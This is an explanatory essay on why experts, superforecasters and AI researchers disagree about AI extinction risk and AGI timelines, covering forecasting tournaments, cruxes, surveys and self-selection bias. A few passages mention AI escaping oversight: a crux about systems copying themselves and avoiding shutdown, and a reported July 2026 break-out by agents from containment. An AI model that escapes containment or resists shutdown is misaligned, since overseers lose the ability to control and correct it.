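The agreement about natural causes suggests that the experts were not gloomier about everything. Geologists and astronomers have millions of years of evidence about asteroids, and both groups could use it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, an analysis by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the same point about other questions with a long record, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. The groups disagreed when they had to forecast something that had never happened.

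Months of discussion did little to resolve the disagreement. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, so they did not move towards the experts. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on the experts' change, because the usual test of statistical significance treats each forecast as independent, and these people had been working in teams. He adds that news during those months may have reassured the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

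### How far to trust the tournament

The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. The organisers advertised on blogs and Twitter, wrote to laboratories and universities, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. According to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended an effective altruism meetup. The 42% is often cited as the share of experts with ties to effective altruism, but going to one meetup is a weak tie, and the figure covers all 80 experts, not just those in AI. Still, according to the report, the sample drew heavily on that community. The 3% is therefore the median of 32 people who thought the tournament was worth several months of their time, and it may be a poor guide to what most AI researchers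 think.

The superforecasters who took part may not be typical either. Three others told Karger they would not take part because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. If they had joined, the superforecasters' median risk estimate might have been even lower.

According to another reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts who joined and 19% of the superforecasters later dropped out. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, though he thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much anyway.

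Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of focusing on the few that mattered. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He recalls one clear success, with a participant who could not see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who gave causal reasoning a mathematical form, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had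 only a superficial understanding of machine learning. A third recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and that the team had a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames.

People may also be unable to express very small probabilities reliably. The organisers put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters and the experts. When they showed these people the known odds of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Perhaps they meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular figure. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the experts or the superforecasters. They are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them would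 probably be smaller, but even a much smaller effect would matter when the dispute is between 3% and 0.38%.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Superforecasters expected AGI somewhat later than the experts, but most still expected it this century. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, according to the report as quoted by Astral Codex Ten. That is still well below the experts' 3%, so timing explains only part of the difference.

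The groups differed more about what capable AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In the discussions, the less worried participants expected regulation or collective restraint to keep people from using dangerous systems, while the more worried ones expected people to use these systems more as they improved. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. It could also reflect a belief about AI alone, if these participants expect AI to make wars and engineered diseases more likely.

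Karger and colleagues argue that the failure to converge is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed rather than weighing the evidence methodically, and did this more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

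That pattern also has an innocent explanation. If AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable than people, somebody who expects disaster in 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. Later events have not shown which camp to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on the questions settled so far and beliefs about existential risk.

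### Looking for evidence that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute responded to the complaint about scattered attention with a second project, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the results can help explain the disagreement but do not show how common either view is.

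The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard during the project.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about a larger dispute. People had to be able to check the answer soon, usually by 2030, and the best cruxes were those that would most change estimates of catastrophe by 2100. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened and if it did not. The researchers could then calculate how much each person expected their estimate to change, and how much of the gap between two people's estimates the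 answer would probably close.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that a leading system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. But they gave the finding only about a 1% chance, so the rise, weighted by its probability, was about a hundredth of a percentage point. Years without such a finding would reassure the concerned participants.

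Resolving one of the best cruxes the participants found would close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or roughly 5%. Some often-debated topics, including AI's near-term effects on the economy and its progress on many specific abilities, were weak cruxes.

Good cruxes are hard to find because an event can be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides only if they give it different odds. Suppose that both sides give some event an even chance of happening by 2030. A concerned participant at 20% would go up to 30% if it happened and down to 10% if it did not, while a sceptic near zero would barely move either way. The gap would end up at about 30 points or about 10, which averages to the 20 points they started with. These participants mostly had similar expectations for the next few years, which left few events that could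 be expected to narrow the gap. The institute observes that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Better questions may exist, and the institute has invited readers to propose them. It assessed the cruxes one at a time, but several results pointing the same way could change people's views more than any single result. It is also unclear whether 5% is unusually low, because nobody had applied these measures to AI forecasts before.

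The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' minds were about whether researchers would learn to control AI's goals. The sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power, because they distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted a demonstration. The July 2026 break-out by OpenAI's agents came close to providing one, but a demonstration changes minds only if people agree on what it shows, and LeCun blamed the containment.

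### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms caused by AI, which included extinction, the loss of at least half the population and a large fall in human well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned participants' was 40%.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned participants at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The concerned participants gave a median date of 2045, and the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed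 about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

When Rodriguez interviewed Karger, she concluded that if sceptics also think AI could go badly wrong, and only expect it to take longer, they might support many of the same precautions with less urgency. That may be too hopeful, because the new question covered both a longer period and a wider range of harms. Spread evenly, the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years is about 3% a century, some 25 times their figure for an existential catastrophe by 2100. They must therefore expect most of the danger in later centuries, or have in mind mainly the lesser harms that the new question included. Many participants in both groups also stressed that they were unsure about such a distant future, and two groups of 11 people can easily arrive at similar medians when they are so uncertain.

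The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned participants, and Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. The organisers judged that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, but a reader of the full report pointed out an omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The concerned group's account of its own position began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which the sceptics' account of that position left out.

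### Whether ignorance explains scepticism

Most AI researchers have never spent 80 hours on the subject, and Field thinks this may be why many are unconcerned. He asked his 111 respondents how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. He found that 63% had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", while 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Similarly, 58% had at most heard the name "scalable oversight", the term for methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

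People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety research rather than from rejecting its premises.

The relationship could also run the other way, with people's views affecting how much they read. People who already find the idea of dangerous AI plausible have more reason to read the literature than people who find it silly. Field's way of finding respondents makes this more likely. Most of his 1,090 invitations went to people who had published machine learning papers, but he also invited AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, who study these concepts for a living. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample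 and held much stronger views than anyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average for the claim about turning AI off was 1.29, while academics averaged 2.93.

The link between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks is also weak. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Knowing the term is also different from knowing the idea. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though far fewer knew the name of the theory that predicts this.

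Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about technology: an extract by Stuart Russell on AI's goals, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This result doesn't rule out an effect, because only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

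The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point, because its sceptics studied the arguments at length and still finished with a forecast of 0.12%. Ignorance cannot be the main reason for their scepticism, though it may still matter for researchers who have never looked into the subject. Field's respondents were generally not hostile to the subject. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate them. But the response rate was about 10%, and those already interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to answer.

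Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning. A sceptic could use this to argue that ignorance causes concern, but that argument would have the same flaw.

### Different starting points

If both sides know the arguments, they may be judging them from different starting points. Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity's rapid extinction seemed unlikely to them. The concerned participants started with cases where a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out.

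Both groups used history, but they disagreed about which cases resemble AI, and neither choice is obviously right. The alarmed group compared AI to the humans who hunted mammoths, but people design AI and can test it first, which mammoths could not do with humans. The sceptics relied on a history of slow change, which is a poor guide if AI can speed up change itself.

People who interpret new evidence in exactly the same way can still disagree because they started from different estimates. Suppose an AI expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and a superforecaster puts it at 0.38%. Both then learn of an event that is twice as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, both should double their odds, which takes the expert to about 5.8% and the superforecaster to about 0.76%. Both are now more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 2.6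 percentage points to 5. To raise a sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The Riemann proof was not that strong, since it could easily have happened in a world where AI remains under control.

The starting point also affects which side seems to bear the burden of proof. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that concerned people rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, whereas sceptics need only point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another agreed but did not think this helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. He took it as a bad sign that these arguments had not persuaded people with excellent forecasting records. He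 also thought concerned people had more to lose by changing their minds, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

His objection is serious, but it assumes that catastrophe is the outcome that needs a long argument. The concerned group held that survival also depends on many things going right. The burden of proof falls on those who predict disaster if humanity will be safe unless several unlikely things happen, but on those who predict safety if keeping control of a far more capable AI is itself difficult. There is no neutral rule for choosing between these two starting points, so appealing to the burden of proof mostly restates the original disagreement.

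People can also agree about a probability and still disagree about the burden of proof. A regulator may ban a drug with a 1% chance of killing the patient, while a court would acquit a defendant with a 50% chance of guilt. People who disagree about a probability can also agree on priorities. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament had very different risk estimates, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks.

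### The influence of colleagues

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Taking cues from peers can be sensible, because a well-informed colleague with similar assumptions who changes her mind has probably seen something worth knowing. But if everyone in a group takes cues from everyone else, the group can keep its view long after the evidence has shifted, and then change it all at once.

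Deference works less well between groups, because people defer only to those they already trust. Karger remembers an expert in the tournament who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the discussion made no progress.

Scott Alexander described the same difficulty in his own case. He had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, then learned that experts and proven forecasters in the tournament had put it far lower. He felt he ought to defer to them and lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He would not go lower, largely because he had read some of the superforecasters' reasons in McCluskey's account and thought them poor.

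Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, found that people's confidence in a technology can depend on how close they are to it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he observed that the engineers who produced a missile's accuracy figures knew many ways those figures could be wrong. People one step away, who were committed to the missiles but had not done the measurements, were much more confident. Outsiders, such as supporters of rival weapons, were highly doubtful. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the technology, a dip that MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

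If AI follows the same pattern, the people who train models should be less sure of its future than the executives, investors and campaigners who rely on what they report. Hinton and Yudkowsky both fit the pattern. Hinton calls his estimate of the chance of doom a wild guess, while Yudkowsky is nearly certain and does not build leading models. LeCun is an exception, because he has spent his career building neural networks and is very confident. People close to a technology can also grow too attached to it to see its faults, as the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen argued about climate modellers in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005).

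It is also unclear who counts as close to the technology. An engineer who makes models faster may know little about how their goals form, and a safety researcher may know little about the engineering. In Field's survey, safety researchers took strong positions while academics averaged near the middle of the scale. This looks like the certainty trough if the academics are the ones closest to the technology. But a group whose members hold strong and opposite views can also average near the middle. Researchers would have to ask people how sure they are, as well as what they believe, to distinguish uncertainty from disagreement.

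## How can self-selection bias a forecast?

A group's members may agree because they influenced one another or because the people who would have disagreed never joined. The second kind of agreement can arise even if nobody reasons badly or gives in to pressure, and each member honestly reports what she thought when she joined.

### The argument from optimistic experts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, applied this idea to AI in the mid-2010s. It called people "optimistic" if they expected AI early, whether or not they welcomed it. Its argument, in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, has four steps.

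1. A person's forecast depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on other things, such as her general optimism about technology.
2. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose AGI research within it.
3. Forecasts of AI rest mostly on personal judgement, so this optimism carries over into them.
4. AI researchers' forecasts therefore run earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned as much, and AGI researchers' forecasts run earlier still.

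AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that who enters the field can bias its average forecast even if individual forecasters are unbiased and merely imprecise. Suppose 100 equally well-informed students guess when human-level AI will arrive, and their guesses scatter evenly around 2060. The students who guess 2040 have the most reason to make a career of AI. If they are the ones who enter the field, its average forecast will be far earlier than 2060.

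The general mechanism is that people who try to choose the option most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated, as the economist Eric Van den Steen showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004). *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers failed to allow for this tendency and were too optimistic about the options they chose.

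How much this applies to AI depends on why people enter the field. Someone who joins an AI company for the salary, or because she is good at mathematics, may have no particular view of when AGI will arrive. AGI research was a small field when AI Impacts wrote, so belief in AGI probably mattered more to people joining it then than it does to people joining the large AI companies of 2026.

Optimism can affect forecasts that rely on personal judgement. An astronomer's temperament does not change her date for the next eclipse, because she calculates it. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting when AGI will arrive, so those forecasts rely on judgement.

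AI Impacts adds that optimists gathering in one group can mislead people because the optimistic groups supply most of the forecasts. This would not mislead anyone who heard from every group in proportion. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers.

### The evidence from early predictions

MIRI commissioned two researchers to collect public predictions about AI. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, added missing ones, and ended up with 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* divides the forecasters into four groups, with these results for predictions since 2000.

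| Group | Predictions | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The groups differ in the direction the argument implies, with AGI researchers predicting AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, and futurists slightly earlier still. But the groups are tiny and the sorting was rough. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) says that a colleague at AI Impacts sorted people quickly, using what he knew of them and some Googling, and probably already knew some of their predictions. She suspects he was more likely to call people futurists if they sounded confident about future technology. If so, the futurists' early dates may partly reflect how he classified people.

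AI Impacts also admits that expertise could explain the gap. AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see that human-level AI is coming before others do. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, could also explain it.

Grace considered whether the spread of forecasts within each group could show which explanation was right. The planning fallacy might shorten every forecast by the same proportion. Selection would give extra weight to the early dates that some other AI researchers also predict. Expertise might produce a narrower band of forecasts or rule out certain dates. All three would produce similar graphs and roughly fitted the data, though Grace found it hard to imagine that selection played no part.

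AI Impacts used the gaps between groups' forecasts to put a rough upper limit on the bias from self-selection. The limit is about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, and several more decades for AI researchers compared with everyone else. AI Impacts reasoned that the other likely explanations for the gaps also make the optimistic groups' forecasts earlier, so selection can't account for more than the whole gap. Most of the bias should also be in the smaller group's forecasts. For example, if AGI researchers make up a tenth of the field and forecast AGI 20 years earlier than the rest, their forecasts are 18 years earlier than the field's average, and the rest of the field's are 2 years later than it.

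The gap may not be an upper limit on the effect of selection. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could push forecasts either way. If knowing more about AGI leads people to expect it later, that knowledge could offset part of the effect of selection, so the full effect could be larger than the gap.

### An influential study and its error

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI used an earlier version of the same collection to analyse 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), they expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement mainly where they quickly learn whether they were right. AI forecasters get almost no such feedback, so little corrects the leanings they started with.

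Armstrong and Sotala found that people most often predicted AI would arrive 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. One popular explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

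Their most striking claim was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. If this had been right, it would have counted against AI Impacts' argument and the rival explanation based on expertise, since both imply that experts' predictions should differ from other people's.

The claim rested on a mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala accepted. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it showed whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

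Armstrong then compared the four groups that AI Impacts had defined. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. Armstrong still saw a preference for that range in every group but the last. But the groups differed, so the dataset is no longer evidence against selection.

### How large the error can be

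The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far a self-selected group's average can stray from the average of the population it came from. Give each person in the population a forecast, *G*, and a number, *R*, which is 1 if she joins the group and 0 if she does not. Let *f* be the fraction who join. The group's average then differs from the population's by the covariance of *R* and *G*, a measure of how far they vary together, divided by *f*. The covariance equals the correlation between *R* and *G* multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting these gives the formula in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

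group average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between joining and the forecast, and *σ* is the standard deviation of forecasts across the whole population. The formula is exact for any group, however it formed, as long as people report their real views.

An invented example shows how a weak correlation can shift a group's average forecast by years. Suppose that 100,000 people know enough about AI to have an informed opinion, and 1,900 of them join a forecasting site, so *f*, the fraction who join, is 0.019. The correlation between joining and forecast year is −0.05, so people who expect AGI early are slightly more likely to join. Forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 years. The square root of (1 − *f*)/*f* is about 7.19, and the error is −0.05 × 7.19 × 15, which makes the group's average forecast about 5.4 years earlier than the population's.

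A correlation of −0.05 between the date people expect AGI and whether they join a group can shift the group's average forecast by more than five years, even though most people would call that correlation negligible. Suppose that half of a population of 100,000 expects AGI in 2035 and the other half in 2065, so that the average is 2050 and the standard deviation is 15 years. The correlation is −0.05 if about 1,290 of the early forecasters and about 610 of the late ones join. People who expect AGI early are then about twice as likely to join, although 97% of them still don't. The group's average is between 2044 and 2045.

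Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen people would estimate the population's average as well as the volunteers do. The answer is approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by *ρ*², which is just under 8 for the 1,900 volunteers in this example. Anyone who mistook the volunteers for a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about eight months either way, but the actual error is more than five years.

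Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not reduce the bias. If membership doubled and people with early forecasts were still twice as likely to join, the group's average would not change, but the supposed margin of error would shrink to less than six months. Meng calls this false confidence from larger samples the Big Data Paradox.

One example of this bias is a 2021 survey run through Facebook, which drew about 250,000 responses a week but overestimated COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). The survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that a poll of about 1,000 people came close to the official figures. The poll's organisers had worked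 to make its sample representative, including by giving tablets to people who were not online.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, objected that Meng's measure does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Similarly, a site whose members' AI forecasts are always five years too early could still correctly show that opinion had moved, provided the mix of members stayed the same. If a breakthrough attracted many excited new members, the trend would be unreliable too.

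Meng's formula measures how far a sample's average is from the population's average opinion, which may be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2040, the volunteers in the example will have been closer to the truth than the population as a whole.

Nobody can calculate the correlation from the volunteers' forecasts alone, because they leave out everyone who did not volunteer. Meng could calculate it for polls before the 2016 US presidential election only because the result later showed how everyone else voted. Doing the same for AGI forecasts would require a reliable survey of the whole informed population. Surveys are open to non-response bias, which is why *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes a check for participation bias.

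The formula also applies to averages, including shares such as the proportion of people who expect AGI before 2040, but forecasting platforms usually report medians, which can behave very differently. In the example with only two dates, about 68% of the volunteers say 2035, so their median is 2035, almost ten years earlier than their average. In other cases the median is steadier, because it does not depend on how late the latest forecasts are. A few extremely late dates pulled the average in AI Impacts' dataset to 2067, while the median was 2037.

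### Leaning or knowledge

The numbers in the example would look the same whether the volunteers were biased or better informed. Suppose first that all 100,000 people are equally well informed, and that temperament alone decides whether they say 2035 or 2065. Those who say 2035 join more often because they find the subject exciting. The group's average is then early only because of who was keen to take part, so a reader should adjust it towards the population's average.

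Suppose instead that the half who say 2035 have read sound research that the others have not, and join more often because reading it made them want to discuss it. The same numbers of people join and give the same dates as before, but adjusting the group's forecast towards the population's average would now discard information. Someone who knew only the dates that all 100,000 people would give could not tell the two cases apart.

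Real groups probably contain both kinds of selection, and one can lead to the other. A person drawn to the subject because she already expects AGI soon will read more about it, and what she learns may be true. Field's survey had the same difficulty, since knowledge of AI safety could either cause concern or result from it.

AI Impacts' standard of comparison is randomly chosen people who then became well informed, which suggests a way to separate the effect of knowledge from that of prior leaning. Researchers could choose people at random, pay them to study AI for several months, and compare their forecasts with those of volunteers. If the newly informed people also moved to early dates, that would be evidence that knowledge, rather than prior leaning, explains the volunteers' early forecasts. Checking past forecasts against outcomes can also help, though someone who correctly predicts next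 year's benchmark scores may still be wrong about AGI.

### Selection after people join

Self-selection continues after people enter a field or join a website. A forecaster may join Metaculus for its election questions and never open the one about AGI, so the roughly 1,900 people behind its AGI forecast chose the question as well as the site. This can improve a forecast if people skip subjects they know little about. But it makes the forecast too early if people skip the question because they think AGI is too remote to be worth their time.

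Self-selection also occurs when people stop following an argument they find unconvincing. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), described how this can produce a group of confident believers whether or not they are right. Some people hear the opening argument for an unusual claim, find it weak and leave. Those who stay hear replies to their objections, and more of them leave at each round. Eventually most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because those who doubted it left before hearing them.

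Suppose 1,000 people consider an argument with five steps, and at each step 30% of those remaining reject that step and leave. About 168 accept the whole argument. They can truthfully say that 70% of the people who examined any given step accepted it, so every sceptic's objection looks mistaken to most people who have considered it. Yet 83% of the original 1,000 rejected the argument at some step.

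The believers may still be right. Readers could give up on a hard proof in the same way, and Noosphere89 pointed out that a small group may sometimes be right because few people can follow the reasoning. Raemon, a reader, replied that critics' answers had helped persuade him of the danger from AI, because the critics kept missing the main points over several years. Noosphere89 accepted this as some evidence, but thought that selection limits how much anyone can learn from arguments.

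Selection can also affect which arguments exist. People who believe AI is dangerous have more reason to spend years developing their case than doubters have to develop the opposing one. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere says he is uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because of selection in which arguments people discover and spread. He lists this separately from problems with how the community reasons, and he still considers the risk important.

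AI Impacts (2015) argues that forecasts of early AI get more publicity, because people who expect AI within ten years worry about it more, and so talk about it more, than people who expect it in a hundred, and because publishers prefer alarming claims. In its example, ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest may have no reason to, so a reader who collected predictions from the books would find only predictions of AI before 2050.

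People who compile predictions can make self-selection bias worse. Kurzweil bet Kapor that before 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which means conversing so well that judges take it for a person. An earlier version of the MIRI dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

AI Impacts estimated the effect of publicity by comparing public statements with surveys, in which similar people had less reason to say something striking. The surveys tended to give later dates, by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. One survey of AGI researchers gave a median of 2040, compared with 2033 for their public statements, but a set of interviews with AGI researchers gave an earlier date, 2031. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identified publicity and the entry of optimists into the field as the only plausible sources of substantial bias.

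### Groupthink and financial interest

Groupthink can produce the same early forecasts by changing people's minds after they join a group. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes a 2011 experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions. When they could see other people's estimates or the group's average, the group became less accurate and its members became more confident.

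Recording people's forecasts before they join a group, and again some months later, would help to separate selection from the group's influence. If newcomers already expect AGI early, that suggests selection. If they arrive with ordinary forecasts and move towards the group's, something inside the group changed their minds, either conformity or learning. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test, because its AI experts and superforecasters made their first forecasts alone. Those forecasts were already far apart, so discussion within the tournament did not create the gap. But many of the experts had probably talked to one another for years beforehand, and the tournament could not measure that influence.

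People who gain financially when others expect AGI soon have a reason to state an early date, or to persuade themselves of one. LeCun suspects the heads of AI companies of this. A chief executive may also have founded her company because she already expected AGI soon, in which case she would have given an early date even without a financial interest. Anonymous forecasts could reveal whether people exaggerate in public, but not whether financial interest has shaped what they sincerely believe. To find that out, researchers would need to know what people thought before they had anything to gain.

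### Selection towards late dates

The people outside a self-selected group are also a biased standard for comparison. When optimists leave general AI research to work on AGI, the remaining researchers are on average more doubtful than the whole field was, though only slightly if few have left. Some of them may have dismissed AGI years ago and never looked at it again. Their forecasts that AGI will arrive late would then reflect old impressions. A survey that reached more of these researchers would be more representative, but not necessarily more accurate.

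The way researchers choose superforecasters may bias the group's AI forecasts toward later dates. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on short-range questions, where the right answer is usually that little will change. A government in power today, for example, will probably still be in power in three months. People who do well on such questions have learned not to overreact to dramatic news, and that habit would mislead them if AI turned out to be an exception. Some of the questions did involve real changes, so forecasters needed to do more than always predict the status quo. But a good record on these questions is weak evidence that someone can foresee something unprecedented.

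People can also leave the pool of general forecasters because they worry about AI. A superforecaster who became convinced that AI might kill everyone could start working on AI safety full time, and a later study might recruit her as a domain expert. Her move would lower the superforecasters' average estimate of the risk and could raise the experts' average, even if no one's estimate changed after she moved.

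## What do AI researchers as a body believe, and can the surveys be trusted?

A survey can reach researchers who would never visit a forecasting website, but those researchers still choose whether to answer. The two best-known surveys of the field seem to contradict each other. The typical respondent in one gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, while only about 3% of researchers in the other named existential risk as their greatest worry.

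### When machines could do everything

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They posted the results in January 2024, and a journal published the final version in October 2025.

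Respondents forecast two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labour", arrives when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Both are more demanding than AGI, because they include physical work.

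The combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For all occupations, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. Grace and colleagues got these dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Tom Adamczewski has published open code for analysing the answers, so anyone can try another method (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

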